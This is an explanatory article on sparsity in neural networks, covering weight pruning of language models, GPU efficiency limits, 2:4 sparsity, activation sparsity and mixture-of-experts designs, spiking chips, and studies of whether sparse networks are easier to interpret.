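Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran SparseGPT on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion weights, in 15 minutes on one GPU, using 128 passages of text. SparseGPT keeps each layer's outputs roughly right, but small errors accumulate from layer to layer and can make the model's predictions wrong. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, describe one-shot pruning as robust up to 50% or 60% sparsity and much worse beyond that. Among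 recent refinements, *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT removes weights and gets lower perplexity at most sparsity levels.

### How far language models can be pruned

Jang and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the reluctance to retrain and not from the models. Their method, BEST, returns to the saliency of 1989. It takes the curvature from running averages of squared gradients that the training algorithm keeps anyway, and it ranks all the weights in the model together instead of layer by layer. It also removes them gradually, quickly at first and then more slowly:

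sparsity at time t = target × (1 − (1 − t/T)³)

Here T is the length of the pruning phase. With a target sparsity of 90%, the model reaches 52% a quarter of the way through the phase and 79% halfway. Training continues during pruning and afterwards, with the pruned weights then fixed at zero.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion weights. The three middle columns show perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. "Retrained" means that the researchers pruned the model with SparseGPT and then trained it for as long as BEST. The last two columns show the BEST models' accuracy in per cent, as an average over seven multiple-choice tests and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

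| Weights removed | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, retrained | BEST | Seven tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 65.09 | 87.64 |
| 70% | 20.43 | 9.27 | 9.00 | 57.83 | 28.05 |
| 90% | 369 | 16.14 | 13.49 | 44.79 | 2.35 |
| 95% | 1,857 | 23.83 | 16.08 | 41.58 | 2.88 |
| 99% | about 38,000 | 38.03 | 23.39 | 38.99 | 2.12 |

Retraining greatly reduces perplexity, and at 70% sparsity the choice of weights hardly matters if retraining follows. At 90% and above, the better saliency measure and gradual removal clearly help. But perplexity understates the damage. At 70% sparsity it rises by less than a third, while the model's mathematics score falls by more than two thirds. In one problem about overtime pay, the 70% sparse model calculated the correct hourly rate but did not multiply it by the number of hours. The 95% sparse model only repeated parts of the question.

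An average score of 39 on the seven tests is not far above guessing, since the model that SparseGPT had pruned to 99% sparsity, with a perplexity of about 38,000, still averaged 31.95. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of reasoning ability and suggest that further training on suitable data might recover some of it.

BEST needs several GPUs because it updates every remaining weight and keeps running averages for each one. Randrianantenaina and colleagues use less memory by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of corrections as they prune in stages, so they can prune LLaMA-2-7B on a single GPU. With the same amount of training text, their method reaches a perplexity of 10.99 at 70% sparsity, compared with 12.58 for BEST. At 90% sparsity BEST does better, with 18.84 compared with 20.98. The dense model's perplexity is 5.47.

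Jang and colleagues also compared pruned models with dense models of about the same size. They pruned OPT-1.3B by 90.5%, to about the size of the dense OPT-125M, and got a perplexity of 25.23, compared with 27.60 for the dense model. For a pair of Qwen2.5 models, the pruned model had a perplexity of 12.03 and the dense one 12.87. Jang and colleagues describe the pruned models' advantage as narrow.

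At a larger scale, a pruned model can be worse than a dense model of the same size. Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-70B by 90%, leaving about 7 billion weights, and report a perplexity of 11.69. The dense LLaMA-2-7B has a far better perplexity of 5.47 and runs on ordinary hardware without special software. The pruned model might improve with more retraining, since it was retrained on only 67 million tokens, but for now the dense model is the better choice at that size. Pruning makes more sense when no good dense model of the right size exists, because training one from scratch takes far more computation.

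### Why scattered zeros rarely speed up a GPU

Han, Mao and Dally (2015) measured both the benefit and the problem in *Deep Compression* by timing the largest layer of AlexNet on a GPU after removing 91% of its weights. The times are in microseconds per image.

| Images processed together | Dense layer | Pruned layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 541.5 | 134.8 |
| 64 | 19.8 | 94.6 |

The pruned layer is four times as fast as the dense one when processing one image, but almost five times as slow when processing 64. This is because fetching a weight from memory takes far more work than using it. Han, Mao and Dally estimate that reading one 32-bit number from main memory takes about 700 times as much energy as adding two such numbers. With a single image, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights, so having fewer of them helps. With 64 images, it can fetch a block of dense weights once and use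 it 64 times, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and GPUs are much better at dense arithmetic than at sparse.

Scattered zeros save little time on recent GPUs, partly because these GPUs have special units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A zero inside a block takes as long to multiply as any other number, so the GPU can skip a block only if everything in it is zero. Such blocks are rare when the zeros are scattered. Even if 99% of the weights are zero at random positions, 92% of the 16 by 16 blocks still contain at least one nonzero weight.

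Storing positions can also cancel out the memory saving at moderate sparsity. If each 16-bit weight needs another 16 bits for its position, a matrix with half its weights removed takes as much memory as the dense one. Han, Mao and Dally reduced this overhead by storing the distance from one remaining weight to the next, which took only 4 bits in AlexNet. They also stored the weights with fewer bits, so positions still made up roughly half of the compressed network. Altogether, AlexNet shrank from 240 megabytes to 6.9.

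The positions of the surviving weights also make memory access irregular. GPUs are fastest when neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers, but in a sparse matrix the surviving weights may need inputs from scattered places in memory. Some rows also have more surviving weights than others, so threads that finish early have to wait. The same problems slow down models that researchers train with sparse weights to make the circuits inside them interpretable.

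Newer software can recover some of the speed when a GPU generates text for one user at a time. Jang and colleagues used a program written for sparse matrices to run LLaMA-2-7B with 95% of its weights removed. The model generated 176 tokens per second instead of 54 and used 2.19 gigabytes of memory instead of 13.6. A twentyfold reduction in weights made it 3.2 times as fast and cut its memory use by a factor of 6.2. The test used a single request on a consumer graphics card, where memory is the bottleneck. A company that serves many users together would be closer to the case of 64 images.

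### The 2:4 compromise

Nvidia solved this by building support for one regular pattern into its hardware. In 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The GPU stores the other two along with their positions, which take 2 bits each because there are four possible positions. With 16-bit weights, each group needs 36 bits instead of 64. The matrix unit uses the positions to select the two matching inputs and does half the multiplications. Every group takes the same time and space, so the work stays regular.

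In theory this makes matrix multiplication twice as fast. When fetching weights is the bottleneck, the speedup is at most 64/36, or about 1.8 times. The gain for a whole model is smaller, because attention and other operations take as long as before. If the pruned multiplications account for 80% of the running time, doubling their speed makes the model 1.67 times as fast. Removing more weights doesn't increase the speed further, since the hardware takes as long to process a group with three zeros as a group with two.

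The pattern also restricts which weights can stay. Suppose the most important half of the weights is scattered at random. Then 31% of the groups contain three or four important weights, and the pattern removes at least one important weight from each of these groups. The model loses about 19% of the weights that unstructured pruning to 50% would have kept, and keeps less important ones in their place. According to Jang and colleagues, regular patterns are easier to speed up but make it harder to preserve quality.

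Some of the lost quality can be recovered without retraining. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that pruning changes the overall distribution of the remaining weights, and that a simple correction lowers perplexity in most of the models tested, for both the 2:4 pattern and the looser 4:8 pattern, which keeps four of every eight weights.

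## Silent neurons and selective experts as a way to save computation

A pruned weight stays at zero for every input. A network can also keep all its weights and, for each input, skip those attached to neurons that output zero. This requires outputs of exactly zero, which the activation functions in common use before about 2011 hardly ever produced. The sigmoid outputs one half when its input is zero, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) outputs zero only when its input is zero.

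### Exact zeros from ReLU

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, argued for ReLU partly on biological grounds. In a common model of a real neuron, the firing rate is zero until the input current passes a threshold, and then it rises. Tanh responds to the opposite of a strongly exciting input with an equally strong negative output, but a firing rate cannot be negative. Glorot and colleagues also expected the zeros to reduce computation and to help separate the factors behind the data. A small change in the input should leave mostly the same neurons active in a sparse representation, whereas almost any change alters most of a dense one. Separating the factors is close to the interpretability motive, although their experiments measured error rates and not whether a person could understand the neurons.

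With random starting weights, about half of all ReLU neurons output zero, because their summed inputs are as likely to be negative as positive. Glorot and colleagues added a small L1 penalty on the activations and trained image classifiers with two or three hidden layers. The error rates below are for networks trained only on labelled images.

| Images | Zeros in hidden layers | Error with ReLU | Error with tanh |
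|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 83.4% | 1.43% | 1.57% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 50.86% | 52.62% |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 68.0% | 32.64% | 36.46% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 73.8% | 16.40% | 19.29% |

ReLU did better on all four, but it differs from tanh both in producing zeros and in passing the training signal through active neurons without weakening it. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero, is a closer comparison, and it too had higher error rates than ReLU on all four sets. Glorot and colleagues then trained 200 networks on MNIST with different L1 penalties. The error stayed about the same from 70% to almost 85% zeros and rose beyond that. The networks were still much less sparse than the brain, which Glorot and colleagues described as 95% to 99% sparse.

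### The lazy neuron phenomenon

Transformers were far sparser, even without a penalty. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a language model that fills in missing stretches of text, and ViT, an image classifier, both with ReLU in their MLP layers. On average, only 3.0% of the MLP activations in T5-Base were nonzero, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16. Both models have 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, so about 92 fire per token in T5-Base and 194 per image patch in ViT-B/16. The share of active neurons began at 50% and fell during training. *BitSparse* reports a similar fall, from 50% to 18%, in a recent 162-million-parameter transformer with squared ReLU.

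Across 800 passages of text, Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first layer of T5-Base, and about 93.5% of the neurons there fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens. The low average firing rate in that layer therefore doesn't come from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do.

A smaller percentage of neurons was active in larger models. In a T5 model with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active. No layer of the shallower models was that sparse. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage, but the number of active neurons still rose, so a wider model needs more computation per token even if it skips every inactive neuron.

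Li and colleagues tested possible causes of the sparsity by removing them one at a time. When they trained ViT with random labels, or on images of random pixels, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They also trained it on an endless supply of random images with random labels, which it could not memorise because it never saw the same image twice. The share of active neurons in some middle layers then rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below the 50% before training.

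They suggest that the sparsity comes from the training process itself. Suppose a layer's output is Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it, and suppose the loss is half the squared distance between this output and a target y. The slope of the loss with respect to the activation of neuron j is

vⱼ · (Σ aᵢvᵢ − y)

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random and independent of y and of each other. Averaged over these weights, every term vanishes except aⱼ times the squared length of vⱼ, which is positive for any active neuron. Lowering the activation therefore lowers the loss, since an untrained neuron adds only noise to the output. This argument covers only the first steps, because the outgoing weights soon stop being random, and it doesn't explain why the share settles near 3%.

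Even when 97% of an MLP layer's neurons are silent, these zeros save just under half of its arithmetic. The layer multiplies by one matrix to compute its neurons and by a second to turn their activations into an output. The zeros make nearly all of the second multiplication unnecessary, but the network has to do the first in full to determine which neurons are silent. In practice, the saving was smaller. Li and colleagues used TopK to limit each layer of T5-11B, a model with 11 billion weights, to 128 active neurons, and the time per token fell by about 10% on one of Google's TPU chips. They describe this as a proof of concept, since the chip has little support for scattered zeros.

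### How later models lost their zeros

Most language models after T5 replaced ReLU with smoother functions. In Llama and Mistral, two widely used families of open models, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The first factor, called the gate, is 2.86 for g = 3, close to the 3 that ReLU would give. For g = −3 it is −0.14, where ReLU would give 0. Because the result is not zero, the computer has to carry out every multiplication. Over 99% of activations in such models are nonzero, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *CATS Blog*. Developers accepted this because smooth functions gave better models, though *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits as minor but consistent.

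Zeros could let gated layers skip more of their arithmetic than older layers without gates. A gated layer has three matrices of equal size: one for the gates, one for the second sums and one for the output. If a gate is exactly zero, the computer can skip that neuron's weights in the other two. Silencing half the neurons saves a third of the layer's arithmetic, and silencing nearly all of them saves almost two thirds.

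### Attempts to restore them

The most direct remedy is to put ReLU back, as *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) proposed. But a model trained with a smooth activation function depends on the small values that ReLU removes. When *CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made the swap in Mistral-7B without further training, the model's average accuracy on eight tests fell from 69.9% to 32.3%. According to the CATS blog, recovering the lost accuracy took 30 billion tokens of additional training.

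CATS keeps the smooth activation function and removes only the values close to zero. Lee and colleagues ran a model on 500 samples of text and recorded the absolute values of the gates in each layer. To silence half the neurons, they used each layer's median as its threshold and set every gate with a smaller absolute value to zero. Without retraining, Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell by about one percentage point to 68.9%. It was 67.1% with 70% of the neurons silent and 43.7% with 90%, so the method works only at moderate sparsity.

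The MLP layers sped up almost as much as expected. With half the neurons silent, an MLP layer should run 1.5 times as fast, and Lee and colleagues measured about 1.4. With 70% silent, the expected speedup is 1.9 times and the measured one 1.7. The measurements came this close because the model generated text for one user at a time, when memory is the bottleneck and the GPU can avoid fetching the weights of silent neurons. The whole model's time per token fell by a smaller share, about 15% with half the neurons silent, because attention and other operations took as long as before.

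A fixed threshold lets the number of active neurons adapt to each token, but makes the amount of computation unpredictable. TopK avoids this by activating the same number of neurons for every token, even though some tokens are easier than others. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) combines the two methods by letting the number vary within limits and allowing more active neurons in the layers most sensitive to losing them. On Llama models, this gave better perplexity and accuracy than either kind of method alone, especially at high sparsity.

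None of these rules avoids computing the gates. To save that work too, a system has to predict which neurons will matter. Deja Vu, a 2023 system for language models with ReLU, trains a small extra network for each layer to predict from the layer's input which neurons will fire. Wrong predictions introduce errors when they leave out a neuron that fires and waste time when they include one that doesn't. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra training. It makes a rough first calculation with the largest inputs and a low-precision copy of the weights, chooses the neurons that seem most important, and then computes only those exactly, in all three matrices.

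*Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the prediction into the model and trains it from the start. Each MLP neuron gets a score from roughly half of the numbers in the residual stream. Only the 8% of neurons with the highest scores then use the other half and contribute to the output. Scoring takes a quarter of the layer's usual arithmetic, and the remaining three quarters are needed for only 8% of the neurons, so the total is 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.75, or 31% of the usual amount. Each token also attends to at most 256 others.

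Choosing the top 8% with a standard TopK routine made training more than ten times slower. You et al. replaced the routine with a threshold equal to the average score plus 1.41 standard deviations, which 8% of scores exceed if they follow a bell curve. They then subtracted the threshold from the surviving scores, the same rule that an L1 penalty produces in sparse coding. The model was trained on the same 2 trillion tokens as Google's Gemma-2 2B and nearly matched it on standard tests. Google has also released a model in which only some layers are sparse. The Gemma documentation's *Gemma3n E4B* page gives a sparsity of 95% for the first ten layers and zero for the rest.

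Cetin and colleagues trained gated language models of up to 2 billion weights from scratch with ReLU and an L1 penalty, a combination already used in 2011. Without the penalty, a model with 5,632 neurons per layer had 911 active on average. With a mild penalty, the average fell below 30 and accuracy hardly changed. The largest model scored 48.8% on seven tests, against 49.1% for its dense counterpart. Quality began to fall when fewer than about 0.5% of the neurons were active. The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens. It was lowest for fragments of web addresses and word beginnings such as "couldn", where the next token is easy to guess, and highest for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde".

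The table compares the arithmetic each design can save in the MLP layers with the measured speed of the whole model. For Spark Transformer, that speed also reflects savings in attention.

| Method | Silent MLP neurons | MLP arithmetic saved | Measured speed-up | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, T5-11B | all but 128 | just under half | 1.1 times | TPU, one request |
| Lee and colleagues | 50% | one third | 1.2 times | GPU, one request |
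| You and colleagues | 92% | 69% | 1.25 to 1.40 times | older GPU, one request |
| You and colleagues | 92% | 69% | 1.35 to 1.79 times | 16-core CPU, one request |
| Liu and colleagues | 70% | up to 70% | up to 1.99 times | generating text |
| Cetin and colleagues | over 99% | about two thirds | 1.2 times | recent GPUs, many tokens together |

In the last row, more than 99% of the neurons are silent, but the speed-up is one of the smallest. If MLP layers account for 80% of a model's arithmetic, as they can in larger models, removing two thirds of that work should make the model 2.1 times as fast. However, Cetin and colleagues tested their models in the hardest conditions for a speed-up, with enough tokens at once to keep the GPU busy with dense arithmetic. Even a 20% gain required special software. A GPU computes a large matrix in small tiles, and the usual sparse format needs a whole row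 before it can pack the nonzero values together. The format Cetin and colleagues designed packs each tile as soon as the GPU has computed it, which avoids extra memory access. It reduced energy per token by 17% in the largest model and made training 22% faster, partly because it saved memory, which left room for larger batches.

Fine-tuning may make existing models similarly sparse. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) describes a way to replace a trained model's activation function and add a penalty until 90% of its MLP activations are zero, with a small increase in loss.

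### How a mixture of experts works

Most large language models avoid the problem of scattered zeros by switching whole blocks of neurons on and off. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts. For each token, the layer works as follows.

1. A router, usually a single small matrix, multiplies the token's residual stream and produces one score per expert.
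2. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and ignores the others.
3. It converts the K scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and K is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27. The computer skips the other two for this token. The next token may go to a different pair.

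Training adjusts the router along with the experts. If the first expert's output was more useful than the second's, training raises the first expert's score. An expert that the router picks often also receives more training, which can make it a still better choice and lead the router to pick it even more. Developers therefore add a penalty or a correction that spreads tokens across the experts. You et al. note that this is one reason reliable training remains difficult.

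OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 36 mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer has 128 experts, and a router picks four of them for each token. The model uses only about 5.1 billion of its roughly 117 billion weights, or 4.4%, for any one token. Almost none of the weights are zero, so the sparsity is in the activations. Skipping the other 124 experts in a layer has the same effect as setting their neurons' outputs to zero.

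### Why mixtures of experts became common

An MoE layer needs very little computation to find its active neurons. In gpt-oss-120b, the router needs about 370,000 multiplications per layer, less than half a per cent of the roughly 100 million needed by the four experts it picks. In the gated networks of Cetin and colleagues, by contrast, computing the gates takes a third of a dense layer's arithmetic.

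A GPU can also run each expert at full speed, because the expert is an ordinary dense network whose weights lie together in memory. When many tokens arrive together, an MoE can group them by expert. With 4,096 tokens and four experts per token, each expert in gpt-oss-120b receives 128 tokens on average, enough for an efficient dense multiplication. If each token instead activates its own scattered set of neurons, hardly any two tokens need the same weights, so the GPU can't combine their work into one dense multiplication.

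A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model benefits less from sparsity when batches are small. If 64 users each generate one token and the choices of expert are spread evenly at random, about 87% of the experts in a layer will have at least one token to process. The GPU then has to fetch most of the weights, as it would for a dense model, although it does far less arithmetic with them. The design also does not reduce storage. An MoE is therefore better suited to a company that serves many users from large machines than to a phone, where memory is scarce.

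Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer reported in 2021 that their Switch Transformer, which picks one expert per token, trained up to seven times as fast as a dense T5 model on the same hardware. The two models used the same computation per token, but the Switch Transformer had many more weights. According to You and colleagues, a dense model is better than a mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of weights, because choosing neurons in fixed groups is less flexible than choosing them individually.

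Newer designs reduce this disadvantage by using more and smaller experts. You et al. describe their model as the extreme case, in which every neuron is an expert. Lee et al. make the same comparison for ordinary gated layers, with the gates as the router. The difference between an MoE and a network with silent neurons is thus mainly the size of the blocks, and current hardware processes large blocks more efficiently. The two approaches can also be combined, since *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* applies its method inside the experts of an MoE as well.

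### Sparse weights and sparse activations together

Numenta, a company that bases its designs on theories of the neocortex, tried to combine the savings from sparse weights and sparse activations. This was difficult for Hunter and colleagues, who developed its "sparse-sparse" networks, because the computer has to match scattered nonzero activations with scattered nonzero weights, and finding the matches can take longer than the skipped multiplications would have.

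Complementary sparsity fixes the positions of the nonzero weights so that several sparse rows fit together. Suppose five rows of a weight matrix each have a fifth of their weights nonzero, and no two rows have a nonzero weight in the same position. The five rows can then be packed into one dense row. The chip multiplies each weight in the packed row by its input and adds the product to the sum for the weight's original row. TopK makes the inputs sparse as well, so the chip only needs to fetch the packed weights at the positions of the active inputs.

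Hunter and colleagues ran such networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can rewire for a particular task, and reported up to 100 times the throughput and energy efficiency of dense networks. This shows that the combined saving is achievable, but they used convolutional networks far smaller than today's language models. The saving also depends on custom circuits that send each product to the right sum. A GPU would have to do this sorting in software because its circuits are fixed and built for dense blocks.

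### Spiking networks and event-driven chips

Spiking networks follow the brain even more closely. A spiking neuron keeps a running total that leaks away over time. Each incoming spike adds the weight of its connection, and when the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets to zero. Suppose the threshold is 1 and half the total leaks away at each step. An input of 0.6 per step brings the total to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, so the neuron fires at the third step. With an input of 0.4, the total never exceeds 0.8 and the neuron stays silent, much like a ReLU neuron below its threshold.

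Event-driven chips do work only when a spike arrives, so a silent neuron causes no arithmetic. They store each neuron's weights next to the circuit that uses them, which avoids traffic to a distant memory. Since a spike is either present or absent, the chip can add weights without multiplying. IBM's TrueNorth chip, announced in 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million connections and ran on about 70 milliwatts, thousands of times less than a large GPU draws.

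However, that figure does not compare equal amounts of work. One spike carries much less information than one activation, so a spiking network usually needs many time steps to process an input. In the earlier example of a layer of 4,000 neurons that feeds 1,000 outputs, if 5% of the neurons fire at each step, 20 steps take 4 million additions, as many operations as the dense layer needs for a single pass. Additions use less energy than multiplications, but sparsity reduces the number of operations here only if the neurons fire less often or the task needs fewer steps.

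In 2021, Davies and colleagues reviewed results from Intel's research chip Loihi and found modest benefits, if any, for conventional feed-forward networks. But some networks with feedback connections and precisely timed spikes needed orders of magnitude less time and energy than conventional methods. A GPU running standard software gains nothing from sparse activity because it updates every neuron at every step, so 20 steps take about 20 times as much work as one, however few spikes there are.

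## Whether networks made sparse for other reasons became easier to understand

Researchers built most of the sparse networks described so far to save memory, time or energy. Since 2019, several groups have tested whether those networks also became easier to understand. Before then, some researchers hoped for this benefit and others did not mention it.

### How early researchers ranked their motives

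Interpretability was already a motive in the early pruning literature, so the motives did not simply arise in the order of biology, efficiency and interpretability. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to trim networks to understand them and to improve their performance. They complained that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". Their introduction lists better generalisation and faster learning before understanding, while their conclusion puts understanding first. Neither list includes reducing the memory or computation a network needs.

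Mozer and Smolensky scored each unit by how much the error would rise without it, removed the unit with the lowest score, retrained the network and repeated. In one task, a network had four on/off inputs, A to D, and had to switch its output on if A and B were both on, or if all four were off. One hidden unit, which scored 1.49, learned the rule about A and B. The other, which scored 0.17, learned the exception for all four being off. Without the exception unit, the network gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right, and a person can describe it in one sentence. Mozer and Smolensky thought that someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right.

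Interpretation was also a main aim in statistics. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave two reasons for wanting an alternative to ordinary regression: more accurate predictions and models that people can interpret. The lasso predicts an outcome y from a weighted sum of inputs. It minimises

Σ (y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)², while keeping Σ |wⱼ| below a chosen limit

An L1 constraint on the weights, like the L1 penalty in sparse coding, sets some values to exactly zero. If a doctor predicts blood pressure from 40 measurements and only five keep a nonzero weight, the doctor can see which five the model uses. This works because the doctor already knows what each measurement means. The inputs in Mozer and Smolensky's small tasks also had known meanings, but we don't already know what a neuron in the middle of a large network means.

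In deep learning, interpretability tended to rank below biological plausibility and efficiency as a motive for sparsity. Glorot and colleagues argued for ReLU from biology and computation, and didn't test whether people could understand the neurons. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, also started from the contrast with biological networks, and argued mainly that sparse networks cope better with noise. Their abstract mentions accuracy, learning speed, computation and power, but not interpretability. Khan and Stavness (2019) call biological plausibility one of the main motivations for training sparse networks. They list interpretability among several benefits proposed by other researchers, who hypothesized that neurons that rarely fire are easier to interpret than neurons that fire most of the time. The 2021 survey by Hoefler and colleagues, which left the question of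 interpretability open, begins with the energy and performance costs of deep learning.

It is therefore fair to say that interpretability came third, after biological plausibility and efficiency, in most deep learning research on pruning and sparse activations from about 2011 to 2021. It often ranked below generalisation and robustness to noise as well. This ranking does not hold for the lasso, *Skeletonization* or sparse attention. Researchers working on sparse attention gave interpretability as one of their reasons for wanting zeros.

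### Counting readable units in a pruned network

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered three ways pruning might affect interpretability. It might expose a simpler computation by removing unnecessary weights, force the network to compress its concepts until people could no longer recognise them, or make no difference.

They tested this on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, using the lottery ticket procedure and resetting the remaining weights to their values from early in training. Pruning removed no neurons, so the pruned network could have as many interpretable neurons as the original.

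To count those units, Frankle and Bau used a method called network dissection, which *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes. It relies on a collection of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. The method marks the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the places that carry a given label:

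overlap score = area that is both marked and labelled ÷ area that is marked, labelled or both

Frankle and Bau counted a unit as interpretable if its score for some concept exceeded 0.05. They examined 2,048 units in each of three networks that had started from different random weights.

Pruning did not make the network more interpretable. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell along with accuracy. Scenes and objects were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Frankle and Bau conclude that the weights a network can lose without becoming less accurate are also unnecessary for its interpretability.

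The test is easy to pass. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels and the label "dog" covers 100, with 10 pixels in both. The score is 10/190, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though nine tenths of the area it marks lies outside the dog label. A polysemantic unit can therefore pass, and the count would not change if pruning made that unit respond only to dogs. Frankle and Bau also studied only one architecture, and they note that removing whole filters instead of single weights might give a different result.

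### Looking for simpler circuits in a pruned network

Pruning might simplify how units work together even if it doesn't make individual units clearer. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that training and pruning produce groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. The stated hope is that such modules will make networks easier for engineers to interpret.

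In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether modular weights lead to simpler decisions. Zhang used Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and then retrained it. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", an algorithm searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's own decision about that class with every other node held at its average activation. A node here is roughly one neuron, one number in an internal representation, or one part of an attention head.

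The weights became more modular. Zhang's score for modularity rose from 0.27 in the dense network to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits did not shrink. On average, they contained 15.0% of the network's 74,160 nodes before pruning (about 11,100) and 15.8% after pruning and retraining (about 11,700), at both sparsities. Both counts are far too large for a person to follow.

Pruning looks much more helpful when circuits are measured by weights instead of nodes. The pruned circuits had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. However, pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights did not fall.

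The comparison also depends on how the circuits are extracted. A smaller circuit may be less faithful, so Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their networks' decisions equally well. Layer normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales activations to a standard size, can also distort the comparison. After most nodes have been ablated, this step amplifies the few that remain, giving them effects they don't have in the full network. Without a limit on this amplification, circuits from pruned networks can look smaller than circuits from dense ones.

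Retraining also makes it harder to isolate the effect of pruning. Zhang gave a dense copy of the network the same extra training as the pruned one. The ability of its individual neurons to tell one class from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.853 to 0.773. The network with 70% of its weights removed scored 0.791. If Zhang had compared the pruned network only with the original, the loss would have looked like an effect of pruning, although extra training alone can cause it.

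A separate test suggests that the circuits capture something the network depends on. Pruning 70% of the weights without retraining reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. It is therefore hard to explain the failure to find smaller circuits by saying that the circuits found weren't real. However, Zhang tested only image transformers that were trained densely and then pruned.

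### Whether sparse attention identifies the words that matter

Attention seems to explain a model's decision directly. When a model classifies a film review, its attention layer gives each position in the text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If most of the weights are zero, a reader could naturally assume that the model used only the words at the few positions with nonzero weights.

The usual function for computing these weights, softmax, never produces an exact zero. An alternative called sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining values add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Sparsemax subtracts 0.3 and gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

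Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) objected in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that attention usually applies to the model's internal representations, not to the words themselves. By the time the model attends to the position of "terrible", the representation there may also contain information from the rest of the sentence.

They trained a small transformer and a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) on two sets of reviews (IMDb and SST) and one set of newsgroup posts (20News). They estimated each word's importance by measuring how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the numbers that represent the word. They estimated the importance of the internal representations in the same way. The table shows how well the attention weights agreed with each kind of importance, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated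 ones.

| Model and data | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Internal, softmax | Internal, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

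Sparse attention usually indicated more accurately which internal representations mattered, but not which words mattered. Agreement between attention and word importance fell in four of the six cases and rose clearly in one. Results were equally mixed with a second measure of importance, based on how the prediction changes when each word is removed in turn.

Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influenced each internal representation, on a scale from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparsemax changed them only slightly. A representation that attention selects therefore can't be treated as representing a single word.

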